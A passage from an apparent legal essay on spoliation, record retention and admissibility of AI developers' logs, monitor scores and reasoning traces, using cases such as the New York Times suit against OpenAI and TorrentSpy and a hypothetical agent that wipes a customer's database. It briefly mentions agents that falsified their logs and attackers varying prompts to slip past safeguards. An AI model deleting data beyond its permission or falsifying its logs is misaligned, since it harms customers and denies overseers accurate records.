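Lidgett (2026) reported in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL* that the two sides were arguing in January 2026 over whether OpenAI had properly maintained its logs. In March, Wang put off deciding a request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law. In a July motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that after the Times sued, OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer conversations and virtually all of the logs from other companies' software, and that it kept deleting after the May 2025 order. More than a million of the conversations chosen for the 20 million sample disappeared before OpenAI produced it. OpenAI substituted others, and replaced a further 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The motion describes the replacements as a tenth of the sample, but these figures come to about 9%.

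The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI misled the court about its ability to search its logs. An OpenAI employee had sworn that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for particular content. The plaintiffs say that Project Giraffe had already produced tools for this, and that OpenAI keeps its logs in searchable tables for 30 days before deleting or compressing them. If so, OpenAI could have searched each month's conversations for news articles and kept the matches, with much less intrusion on other users' privacy.

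They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to treat it as proven that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" use of their articles, and to tell the jury so. They also want their legal fees paid.

OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In August the company told the court that the plaintiffs were seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). It also argued that the motion mischaracterised events and complained about routine discovery practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). OpenAI in turn accuses the Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times'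 lawsuit*, a timeline that runs to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion.

Some of the motion's complaints are much weaker than others. The alleged harm includes tens of billions of compressed conversations, but compressed data isn't lost if OpenAI can decompress it, and the sample of 20 million conversations came from compressed storage. The deletions before May 2025 were broadly in line with a known policy, and Wang had refused to order wholesale preservation that January. OpenAI still had its ordinary duty to preserve evidence, but her refusal makes it harder to infer that OpenAI intended to deprive the plaintiffs of it.

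The missing conversations from the sample are a bigger problem for OpenAI. The plaintiffs had already asked for them, so they were clearly relevant. The sample is also almost the only source of conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web while answering, because the 88 million that OpenAI produced later include none. Any deletion between 13 May and 26 September 2025 may have violated the order, in which case the plaintiffs would not need to prove intent. The motion says that OpenAI considered complying with the order but took no steps to do so. However, the stipulation, which the plaintiffs signed, refers to "segregated data tables that OpenAI created in response to the Preservation Order", so OpenAI must have taken some steps.

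Intent could still decide how far the sanctions go. The plaintiffs need only show that intent is more likely than not, and they quote a 2021 decision in which Stein himself wrote that a court may infer intent from a failure to preserve, even where the party has a credible explanation. Without intent or a violated order, the finding they want about what the logs show would be hard to justify. The drafting committee warned judges not to use the milder measures in Rule 37(e) to get the effect of an adverse inference. The judge also cannot easily turn to the court's general power to punish misconduct. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, another Judicature article, explains that the committee meant the rule to displace that power for the measures it covers.

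### The crash data Tesla said it didn't have

Missing data is sometimes found later. In April 2019 a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and struck a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Within minutes, the car had sent a file of crash data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. In the lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company said it did not have the file. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla then found the file on its servers. Tesla denied hiding it. In August 2025 a jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages.

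Because the expert recovered the data, Rule 37(e)'s sanctions for lost data were of little use to the plaintiffs. A court can still punish a party for failing to produce what it has, and jurors can draw their own conclusions about a company that overlooks such a file. But the plaintiffs were lucky that a copy survived in the wreck. When an AI agent runs on the developer's servers, there is no wreck from which an expert could recover the data. Lindmoor could examine its own systems and find the commands that deleted the bookings, but the reasoning trace might exist only at Corvane.

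### Thirty days at Corvane

Suppose Corvane deletes agent logs and reasoning traces after 30 days but keeps alerts and staff chats for a year, and no statute requires it to keep anything longer.

| Date | What happens | What Corvane may delete |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | The agent wipes Corvane's own database, and the monitor raises an alert. | Anything due for deletion. Nobody outside has lost anything. |
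| 6 May | The log of the April session expires. | The April log. |
| 19 May | The agent deletes Lindmoor's bookings and backups. Corvane doesn't know yet. | Anything due for deletion. This is the last such day. |
| 20 May | Lindmoor reports the loss and asks who will pay for it. | Only logs with no bearing on the dispute. The duty has begun. |
| 27 May | Lindmoor's lawyer demands that Corvane preserve its records. | The same. The duty is already a week old. |
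| 18 June | The log of the May session expires. | Not this log. Deleting it is spoliation. |
| 3 August | Lindmoor sues. | Without a hold, every log from before July is already gone. |

Corvane could argue that one message to its support desk did not make a lawsuit foreseeable, and a judge might accept that the duty to preserve began on 27 May. It couldn't plausibly argue for 3 August. If it claims that its June report is protected because it prepared the report for expected litigation, it will have trouble explaining why it didn't expect litigation when it deleted the log that month.

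If the deletion job ran on 18 June because nobody thought to stop it, the judge would probably order a measure to cure the prejudice to Lindmoor. The judge might let Lindmoor's lawyers tell the jury about the missing trace, and bar Corvane from suggesting that the trace would have shown the agent being careful. If a manager noticed the date and told the engineers to leave the job running, the judge could instruct the jury to presume that the trace would have hurt Corvane's case.

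Corvane is not penalized for losing the April log, but its engineers no longer have it when they investigate in June. They have only a short alert and a reviewer's note to compare with the May deletion.

### Does the rule reward short retention?

A company that expects to be sued one day, but not by anyone in particular, can choose a short retention period for its records and follow it with little legal risk. The period has to be in place before a specific lawsuit becomes foreseeable. In *Micron v. Rambus* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a finding of spoliation against a chip designer that had adopted a document-destruction policy as part of its plan to sue manufacturers, and had held "shred days" to carry it out. A developer that cut its retention period from a year to a week just after a serious accident would invite the same finding, but probably wouldn't if it had made the cut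 two years earlier to protect its users' privacy.

Gross argues in *A Safe Harbor from Spoliation Sanctions* that the threat of sanctions makes companies keep far too much electronic data, at great expense. That is plausible, because a company can't be sure when a judge will later decide the duty to preserve began, or what the judge will call relevant. Logs can also help the defence. In Silvestri's case, the airbag control unit's memory showed no fault, although his expert questioned whether it was the original unit.

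A company can easily combine short retention in ordinary times with very broad holds after an accident. This combination is bad for safety because the company keeps the logs of the accident but has already deleted those of earlier near misses, which might have shown how to prevent the accident.

A large AI developer may never be free of litigation. Judge Scheindlin wrote that a duty to keep everything "would cripple large corporations" that are "almost always involved in litigation". What a company must keep therefore depends on the particular dispute. OpenAI can face dozens of lawsuits and still delete a recipe request from a user with no connection to them, unless a judge orders otherwise, as Judge Wang did in an order that lasted four months.

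The duty to preserve is hardest to judge for records that closely resemble those in suits the developer already faces. When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, nobody had been hurt, and a court would probably have treated later deletion of the chats as routine. The duty must have begun almost as soon as OpenAI learned who had carried out the shooting, well before the families sued. Since those suits, a developer that bans a user for planning violence has more reason to expect a claim if the user goes on to hurt someone. Courts haven't settled whether that requires the developer to keep the chats before anything happens. It probably doesn't, because most of those users will never hurt anyone, but the argument for a duty gets stronger with each similar case.

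UBS could also argue that it had no cheap way to sort its backup tapes. An AI developer that already runs software over its users' conversations to find the dangerous ones can't make that argument about those conversations, so it has a weaker excuse for deleting them than a competitor that doesn't monitor its users' conversations.

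## Choosing not to create a record

That competitor has no alerts to delete. Spoliation applies only to evidence that once existed, and Rule 34 does not require a company to create records for its opponent. Deleting a risk score after a customer threatens to sue can bring sanctions, but a developer that never computes the score breaks none of the rules described so far, unless a statute requires that record.

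A 2002 lawsuit over ReplayTV, an early digital video recorder, tested this limit. Television and film companies had sued its maker, SONICblue, and a magistrate judge ordered the company to collect data on how customers used the device. According to Associated Press' *Judge Reverses Order for Sonicblue to Track, Share Viewer Data*, SONICblue would have had to write software that tracked every programme people watched and every advertisement they skipped. Mondaq reports that Judge Florence-Marie Cooper reversed the order because the data had never existed and the law did not require SONICblue to create it. Five years later, Cooper had to decide whether the same reasoning applied to data that existed for a few hours.

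### The TorrentSpy order

TorrentSpy was a search engine for torrent files, which tell a computer where to download a larger file, often a film. Hollywood studios sued its operators in February 2006 and wanted to show that visitors were using the site to find the studios' films. TorrentSpy's server software could log each request, but the company had switched that feature off. Each request stayed in the server's working memory, or RAM, for at most about six hours.

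In May 2007, Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Chooljian ordered TorrentSpy to start saving which files visitors requested, when they requested them, and a masked version of each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. TorrentSpy's lawyers replied in their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Objections* (Rothken, Kovsky and colleagues, 2007) that such data "has never existed" at the site and that Judge Cooper had already settled the question in the ReplayTV case. According to Proskauer (2007), Chooljian reasoned that the data was already in memory, so saving it did not create a new document.

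In *Columbia Pictures, Inc. v. Bunnell*, Cooper (2007) upheld the order. She consulted dictionary definitions of "store", noted that the drafters meant Rule 34 to cover every kind of electronic storage, and relied on an appeals court ruling that software loaded into RAM is fixed enough to count as a copy under copyright law. She read the rule as requiring only that data last long enough for someone to obtain it.

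Chooljian refused to punish TorrentSpy for the requests it had not saved before her order. Security Kernels' *Battering Ram* (2007) quotes two of her reasons: nobody had specifically asked the company to keep data that existed only in RAM, and the company had not violated any preservation order.

Chooljian was less forgiving about a change TorrentSpy had made a month before her hearing. It had hired another company, Panther, whose servers received visitors' requests in place of its own. She found that TorrentSpy still controlled the data because it could route the requests back to its own servers whenever it liked, and she held the timing of the change against the company.

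The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that every keystroke passes through RAM, so the decision could apply to everything a digital device does (EFF). This is a fair criticism of Cooper's definition, because if RAM counts as storage, almost everything a computer calculates counts as a record that existed. But the order also rested on the facts of the case. The data was central to the dispute, the studios had no other source for it, and TorrentSpy could save it by turning on a feature it already had. Both judges limited their rulings to those facts, and LLRX's *E-Discovery Update* (2007) predicted that the decision would apply only in narrow circumstances.

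Other courts don't have to follow Cooper, and the federal court in Delaware starts from the opposite position. Its default standard doesn't require parties to preserve RAM or server logs unless someone shows good cause, according to eDiscovery Today's *Preservation of RAM* (2025). But judges still order website operators to keep such data. In 2021 a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Tofig Kurbanov, who ran two sites that turned YouTube videos into audio files, to preserve and produce data from his web service. Kurbanov defied the court's discovery orders, refused to attend his deposition, and lost by default, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Report and Recommendation* (2021).

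TorrentSpy also tried to avoid having the data. In August 2007 it stopped accepting visitors from the United States, according to The Register (2007). It also removed cached files from its site, and the magistrate fined it $30,000 after the studios complained that it was violating her order (Los Angeles Times' *Court smacks TorrentSpy* (2007)). In December Cooper entered a default judgment against the operators. She later set damages at $30,000 for each of 3,699 films, a total of $110,970,000. The site had already shut down by then (Los Angeles Times' *Defunct TorrentSpy kicked while down* (2008)).

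Cooper had grounds for that judgment other than TorrentSpy's refusal to keep logs. According to Electronic Discovery Law's *Terminating Sanctions Warranted for Willful Spoliation of Evidence* (2007), TorrentSpy had deleted or altered forum posts, removed directory headings that named copyrighted works, destroyed users' IP addresses and withheld the identities of its moderators. Apart from the moderators' identities, these were all records that the company had possessed and then destroyed or changed. (The finding about IP addresses is hard to reconcile with its lawyers' statement that it had never recorded any.) TorrentSpy received no penalty for the years in which it had kept no logs.

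### Traces, scores and activations

The TorrentSpy order applied only to future data, so a similar order would be of limited use to people an AI system has already hurt. The studios were complaining about ongoing conduct, so they could try to prove their case with data from future visitors. Lindmoor needs the reasoning trace from 19 May. If Corvane's system discarded that trace when the session ended, an order issued in August can't bring it back. The order could only make Corvane save new traces, which might show how often the agent still deletes things it shouldn't.

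Reasoning traces from those future sessions would be easy to save. They are text that the developer's software already handles, so saving them might take one changed setting. A trace may also be the only explanation of why an agent ran a command. Monitor scores would be even easier to save, because each score is a single number. A judge who followed Cooper would probably order Corvane to save both if they mattered to the case. Lindmoor would have trouble knowing what to ask for, because a customer can't see that a monitor is scoring the agent's actions.

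Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text, and they cost far more to store than the text itself. A hypothetical model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token (a word or part of one), would generate 2 megabytes of activations per token. A session of 50,000 tokens would produce 100 gigabytes of activations but only about 200 kilobytes of text.

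Recalculating activations is usually cheaper than storing them. If the developer has saved the full text of a session and the exact version of the model, an expert can feed that text through the model and get nearly the same activations. The prompt alone isn't enough, because the model may answer it differently the second time. Chooljian's order depended on there being no other source for the data, so a court would have little reason to make a developer store activations in bulk and more reason to make it keep the old model. There is little law on this. Cen and colleagues list the retention of model versions and "intermediate artifacts" among the contested issues in AI cases, but their only example is the Times's suit against OpenAI.

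### Four developers

Suppose four developers each sell a coding agent, and on 19 May each agent wipes a customer's database. The customers complain the next morning and ask who will pay.

| Developer | How it deals with risk | The score from 19 May | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardley | It runs no monitor. | Never existed | A claim that it should have monitored the agent |
| Benwick | A monitor scores each action, then discards the score within seconds. | Gone before the complaint | An order to start saving scores |
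| Calder | A monitor scores each action, and Calder keeps the scores for 24 hours. | Due for deletion that afternoon | Sanctions for spoliation |
| Dunmore | Engineers talk about risky behaviour by phone and write nothing down. | Never existed | Engineers' testimony under oath |

Only Calder can commit spoliation of the score. Its duty to preserve probably begins with the complaint, which gives it a few hours to find the score and stop the deletion job. If it misses the deadline through confusion, Rule 37(e) should protect it from the harshest sanctions, since nobody meant to deprive the customer of evidence. It could still have to pay for the customer's extra work or explain the loss to a jury. Keeping scores for a month would make Calder safer by giving it weeks to react. A developer that worries only about sanctions would therefore keep scores either for a reasonably long time or not at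 all.

Benwick has no such deadline. The score was gone before anyone complained, so Benwick had no duty to preserve it. Benwick's position gets worse if the customer's lawyer demands in writing that it keep scores from now on. TorrentSpy escaped sanctions partly because nobody had made a specific request like that, and Benwick would lose that excuse.

Under the ReplayTV ruling, a court probably could not make Ardley build a monitor for the customer. But Rule 34 lets a party test and sample data the other side already has. If Ardley kept the agent's action logs, the customer's expert could run a monitor over them and tell the jury what score the deletion would have received. Ardley would then have to explain why it hadn't run a monitor itself.

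Dunmore has no duty to record its calls. Fred von Lohmann, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued against the TorrentSpy order on the ground that a court "would never think to force a company to record telephone calls" (EFF's *Public Interest Groups Urge Court to Block Radical Expansion of Discovery Rules*). For this reason, lawyers sometimes tell clients to discuss dangers by phone. But the customer can question Dunmore's engineers in depositions, and an engineer who remembers saying that the agent was dangerous has to admit it. By then the engineers may have forgotten much of what was said, or may disagree about it. Dunmore also loses the chance to show that the calls were careful and sensible.

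### Zero retention in practice

Some developers already work partly as Benwick does. OpenAI offers a moderation service that checks text for harmful content. According to its terms, OpenAI keeps no data from that service.

Under OpenAI's Zero Data Retention contracts, the company's software examines each request for misuse as it comes in. But OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) not to keep the prompt or the model's response afterwards.

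Even under a zero-retention contract, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It may also store encrypted key/value tensors, which are intermediate calculations the model makes from a prompt, on its machines for up to 24 hours to save computing time. That is up to four times as long as TorrentSpy's requests stayed in RAM, so this data would count as stored under Cooper's definition. It's less clear how a plaintiff could use it. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

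Discarding everything can make misuse harder to detect. Anthropic defends its 30-day retention rule by arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will get past a model's safeguards. A monitor that deletes each request after examining it could miss the pattern.

In August OpenAI proposed a way to look for such patterns without holding the data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the proposal with Anthropic's policy. In OpenAI's system, called Private Safety Processing, the content stays in storage that the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns across it, and the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the problem's category and severity. Anthropic plans to offer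 a similar customer-cloud system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Its alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

These systems split the evidence between two companies. Suppose that in April Corvane's agent had wiped a database belonging to another customer, a hospital, under an arrangement like OpenAI's. Corvane would have a one-line record that its software had detected a severe problem of a certain type. The hospital would have the commands, the reasoning trace and the full alert. Corvane would have reason to worry but might not be able to fix the agent unless the hospital shared the details. Lindmoor might never learn which customer to ask, and if it did, it would have to subpoena a hospital that had no part in the dispute.

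A court order also overrides a zero-retention contract. TorrentSpy's policy against tracking its visitors did not stop Judge Chooljian from ordering it to keep logs. TorrentSpy had also put its servers in the Netherlands and argued that Dutch law forbade the logging. Judge Cooper found that it had not proved this, and added that a foreign law would not have taken away her court's power to order production anyway. Judge Wang's 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT's logs did not cover OpenAI's zero-retention customers, but their prompts still pass through OpenAI's memory, and the plaintiffs could have cited Cooper's ruling to ask for those too. They would probably have failed, because OpenAI had tens of billions of other conversations for them to study.

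### Records minimization by design

Patrick Meson, a senior lawyer at the French bank Société Générale, argued in July 2026 that companies should plan to have fewer records. In *The Documentation Paradox*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he notes that the law often protects a company only if it can document what it did. A board accused of ignoring a danger, for example, defends itself with its minutes. But office AI tools now produce records that nobody decided to make. A meeting that once left only approved minutes may now leave a recording, a transcript, a summary, a list of actions, a prompt history and several drafts. These can contradict the minutes or expose legal advice, and once a lawsuit is likely, the company may have to preserve all of them.

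Meson proposes "records minimization by design", which means setting up the tools to create fewer lasting records and delete the rest automatically. The company would decide in advance what counts as the official record of each activity and put everything else on a deletion schedule that a legal hold can suspend. It would switch off AI notetakers in meetings with lawyers. The board would check that this system exists without reviewing what the tools produce. As an alternative for routine meetings, Meson suggests having a named person approve the AI's summary as the official record and letting the raw material expire.

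The proposal covers only material that the company has no legal duty to keep. The company must apply the policy consistently, monitor it, and suspend deletion as soon as a duty to preserve arises. Meson cites Google's disappearing chats as a warning and says that aggressive deletion is not a safe default.

This advice is sensible for a bank's meetings but much less suitable for an AI developer's safety work, which Meson does not discuss. A company that throws away a meeting transcript still has the minutes and the people who were there, but if it throws away an agent's action log, it may have no other account of what the agent did. Even for meetings, the policy can remove something valuable. Meson worries about the "aside a careful minute-taker would omit", and the Corvane engineer's suggestion that the agent should ask a person before deleting anything was that kind of remark. If the engineer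 had made it in a meeting, the minutes might record only that the team had discussed the agent's reliability.

### Good reasons and convenient ones

Developers also have good reasons to keep less data that have nothing to do with legal risk. Their customers send them medical records, business plans and unpublished research, and a company can't leak or misuse data it no longer has. Keeping data responsibly is also expensive. Anthropic, for instance, says it limits access to a small group of approved reviewers and records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Declining to store 100 gigabytes of activations for every session is not, by itself, a reason to suspect a developer of hiding something.

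A company that mainly wants to avoid lawsuits can give the same reasons, so they are weak evidence of its motive. Timing is better evidence. TorrentSpy's arrangement with Panther looked suspicious because it began a month before the hearing, whereas OpenAI was offering zero retention to businesses long before most of the current suits over chatbot harm. It also helps to check whether the company's conduct fits its explanation. TorrentSpy said it was protecting its visitors' privacy, but Cooper noted that, beyond answering their requests, it had mainly used their information by disclosing it to advertisers for money.

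The most useful way to test a company's reason for discarding records is to check whether it covers everything discarded. Privacy is a strong reason to delete the text of a session, but a weak one to delete a record that an agent wiped a database without permission on 6 April. OpenAI's design suggests that a developer can keep an alert's category and severity without seeing any content. Cost can't explain discarding a score that takes up a few bytes. A developer that keeps the results of tests its model passed and deletes the results of those it failed will struggle to explain this by privacy, security or cost.

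A company can also have both motives, and outsiders often can't tell which mattered more. If a lawyer recommended short retention because of lawsuits, privilege will usually keep that advice from the plaintiff. Customer pressure is easier to verify. It explains the retreat from the 30-day rule that Willing describes, though that change also left Anthropic with fewer records that a court could order it to produce.

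## Business records and the admissibility of logs

A record that a developer has kept and handed over to a plaintiff may still be inadmissible at trial. The opposing party can object that the record is irrelevant, that it may not be genuine, or that it is hearsay. The same objections matter at summary judgment, because the judge can generally consider only material that a party could present in admissible form at trial.

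Records are rarely excluded as irrelevant, because the test for relevance is about as loose as in discovery. However, Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude a relevant item if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. A judge might, for example, exclude a message in which a Corvane engineer jokes about dentists.

Authentication means showing that an item is what the party says it is. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Lindmoor would easily meet this standard because it got the documents from Corvane's own files, and courts usually treat that as good evidence that documents are genuine.

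Hearsay causes more trouble. Suppose a Corvane tester wrote in March that the agent had passed a new set of deletion tests. If Corvane offers the note to prove that the agent did pass, Lindmoor can object that it cannot cross-examine the tester about how the tests were run. Corvane could call the tester as a witness, but the tester may have left the company or forgotten the details by then, so Corvane would rather use an exception to the hearsay rule.

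### What counts as a business record

Rule 803(6) is the exception that matters most to companies. It covers a record of an "act, event, condition, opinion, or diagnosis" (Open Casebook, *803(6) and 902(10)*) and has five conditions.

1. Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time of the event.
2. The organisation kept the record in the course of its regular activity.
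3. Making such records was a regular practice of that activity.
4. The custodian of the records or another qualified witness shows all of this, in testimony or in a written certificate.
5. The opponent does not show that the source of the information, or the way someone prepared the record, makes it untrustworthy.

The exception assumes that companies need accurate records for their own purposes. *§ 33.10 Business Records*, part of a legal treatise, observes that most businesses can't operate for long without them, and quotes the rule's drafters on the "habits of precision" that come from regular record-keeping.

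If Corvane runs the same tests before every release, and its testers fill in the same form on the day of the test, the March results should qualify. But if the tester tried the agent out of curiosity and emailed a colleague that it looked fine, the email fails the third condition, as many work emails and chat messages do. In *Morisseau v. DLA Piper* (2008), a federal judge in New York observed that an email isn't a business record just because someone wrote it inside a business.

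### The train engineer's statement

A record made as a regular practice doesn't always qualify as a business record. On Christmas Day 1940, a train hit a car at a crossing in Massachusetts, killing a woman and injuring her husband, who sued the railroad. Two days after the crash, a railroad official and a state representative questioned the train's engineer. The engineer signed a statement but died before the trial. The railroad offered the statement as a business record, arguing that it routinely took such statements after accidents.

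In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a railroad's accident report. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the primary use of such reports was "in litigating, not in railroading". If they were admissible as business records, a company could get its own account of every accident into evidence by routinely writing one.

Later courts have read *Palmer* narrowly. In *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), a brakeman blamed his fall from a freight car on a faulty brake, and a federal appeals court let the railroad use its accident and inspection reports as evidence. The employees who wrote them had not been involved in the accident and had little reason to fear blame for it. The railroad also had to report such injuries to a federal agency. Under the current rule, *Palmer* matters mostly to the fifth condition, because someone who expects a lawsuit has a motive to slant the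 account.

A court could admit or exclude Corvane's June report, which Corvane finished after Lindmoor's lawyer had written to the company. The report would look much like the train engineer's statement if the engineers who built the agent wrote it and Corvane had never investigated an incident before. Corvane would have a better argument if it investigated every serious incident, gave the job to people from another team, and used the reports to fix its products. But it could hardly offer the report as a routine business record if it had also withheld it as work product, on the ground that it was prepared for litigation.

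### When an entry is missing

Rule 803(7) lets a party use the absence of an entry to prove that something did not happen. The organisation must have regularly kept records of such matters, and the opponent can defeat the exception by showing that the records are untrustworthy.

This is useful to a developer with complete logs. If Corvane's software records every deletion by every agent, and a year of logs contains only the April and May incidents, Corvane can argue that there were no others. It can't argue this about months whose logs it has discarded, or if its engineers record only the deletions they consider serious.

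Plaintiffs can use the rule too. Suppose Corvane's policy requires a manager's written approval for any release that has failed a test, and the file for the March release contains no approval. Lindmoor can argue that nobody approved the release. A company that adopts a procedure for recording its decisions therefore takes on some risk, because a missing record can become evidence that someone skipped a step.

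### Logs that no person wrote

The hearsay rule usually doesn't cover automatic logs, because it applies only to what a person asserts. The standard example is *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), in which Border Patrol agents arrested a man near the Mexican border and prosecutors charged him with illegally re-entering the United States. He said he was still in Mexico when he was arrested. An agent had recorded the location with a GPS device, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a digital tack, labelled with the coordinates, north of the border.

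The appeals court reasoned that the satellite image, like a photograph, contained no claim. The tack was a claim about where the coordinates were, and it would have been hearsay if someone had placed and labelled it by hand. But the program had positioned it automatically, so no person had made the claim. California's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about data from red-light cameras in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014).

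The same reasoning covers Corvane's action log. When the logging software records that the agent deleted a database at a particular time, no person is asserting anything. The reasoning trace is also outside the hearsay rule, at least if Lindmoor uses it only to show what text the model produced before it acted. Showing that the text reveals the real cause of the deletion is harder, and Lindmoor would probably need an expert to do it.

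Courts deal with machine error mainly through authentication. Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate an item by describing the process or system that produced it and showing that the process or system "produces an accurate result". Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to do this in a written certificate, with advance notice to the other side, so Corvane would not have to send an engineer to court just to authenticate a log.

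*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, examines how courts use that rule. A search of federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 found only 19 that discussed authentication under it. The evidence was admissible, or potentially so, in 12. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two. These numbers are small and come from disputes that led to a written opinion, so they can't show how often logs fail in ordinary cases.

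A federal court in Mississippi held that certificates alone were not enough to admit data on a UPS truck's movements, because they did not address the accuracy of the system that had collected the data. A certificate from Corvane should therefore explain where the file came from, how the logging software captures each command, and why the result is accurate.

That could be difficult for an AI agent, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their logs. An opponent who knew this could reasonably ask whether Corvane's agent could write to its own log. Corvane could answer more easily if separate software that the agent couldn't reach did the recording.

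Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that evidence from an AI incident also needs documented custody and protection against alteration. A common safeguard is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. Rule 902(14) lets a party authenticate a copy by certifying that its hash matches the original's.

### A summary written by a model

Suppose Corvane asks a model on 20 May to read the logs and explain what happened. The model writes a page saying that the agent mistook the live database for a test copy and that a confirmation step would have prevented the deletion. Under a literal reading of the rules, this page isn't hearsay because no person wrote it, and the same is true of the tack on the map. But Google Earth placed the tack by a fixed calculation, whereas the model chose which events to mention and inferred a cause. It is odd that an engineer's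 explanation of the log is hearsay if Corvane offers it to prove the cause, when a model's explanation of the same log probably isn't.

The summary can still fall under the rule if it becomes or contains someone's statement. If a Corvane manager signs it and sends it to Lindmoor as the company's explanation, it becomes Corvane's own statement. If it repeats what an engineer wrote in chat, the engineer's words are still a person's assertion.

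Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would close the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. According to the abstract quoted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin argues that the existing hearsay exceptions would separate the AI statements that courts should admit from those they should exclude. His proposal is attractive because it would treat the engineer's explanation and the model's alike, but some exceptions would fit awkwardly. The business records rule, for instance, requires information from "someone with knowledge", and courts would have to decide whether a model that had read the logs qualified.

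### Proposed Rule 707

The federal judiciary has been considering another approach, which would test AI output for reliability in the same way as expert testimony. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft Rule 707, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee rewrote the draft a year later after public comment. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the new text.

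The revised rule would apply when a party offers "a product of artificial intelligence" without an expert and the content would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. The party would have to show that the evidence will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The party would usually need an expert to explain how the system produced the output, although a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

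This rule probably would not cover Corvane's action log, because a list of commands is not an expert opinion. It would cover the model's explanation of the deletion. It might also cover the April alert, if Lindmoor used the alert to prove that the agent's behaviour was dangerous and not merely that Corvane had received a warning.

In its draft note, the committee tells judges to consider what records an AI system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. This would give developers a reason to keep more records. Benwick, the developer that discards its monitor's scores within seconds, would find it hard to convince a judge that the monitor was reliable.

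Some critics of the proposal see no problem to solve. In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness reported finding no case in which a party had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both claims could be true, because the witness's claim covered only generative AI, which doesn't include facial recognition.

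Most commenters thought the original phrase "machine-generated evidence" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that it would literally include a computer printout. The committee accepted this and limited the new draft to AI. Its definition is still broad, though, covering systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to replace human experts with software. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her point is persuasive because, without the rule, a party can sometimes offer AI output through a witness who only ran the software. But requiring an expert would also cost money. Cen and colleagues list the shortage of independent experts among the barriers plaintiffs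 already face, while a developer can usually find an expert among its own staff.

The committee did not send the new draft out for comment. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Even if the committee revives it, the rule could not take effect before December 2029, so for now judges must use the existing rules.

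### One company's words, two sets of rules

The hearsay rule treats a company's internal writing differently depending on who offers it as evidence. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it. This includes an employee's statement about a matter within the scope of the job, made while still employed. The opponent doesn't have to show that the employee was careful or wrote such things regularly. In an example from Indiana University teaching notes, a landlord who recorded extensive damage in a document can use it against the tenant only if it meets the conditions for a business record.

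An employee's statement can be admitted against the employer even if the employee had no first-hand knowledge of what happened. In *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978), an employee of a wolf sanctuary kept a wolf at home, and a neighbour found a small boy injured beside it. Nobody had seen a bite. The employee, who had not been there, left a note telling the sanctuary's president that the wolf had bitten a child. The appeals court held that the jury should have heard about the note, and that minutes of a board meeting that discussed the incident were also admissible against the sanctuary. An engineer who writes "our agent did this" an hour after an outage, before anyone has checked the logs, creates the same risk for the company.

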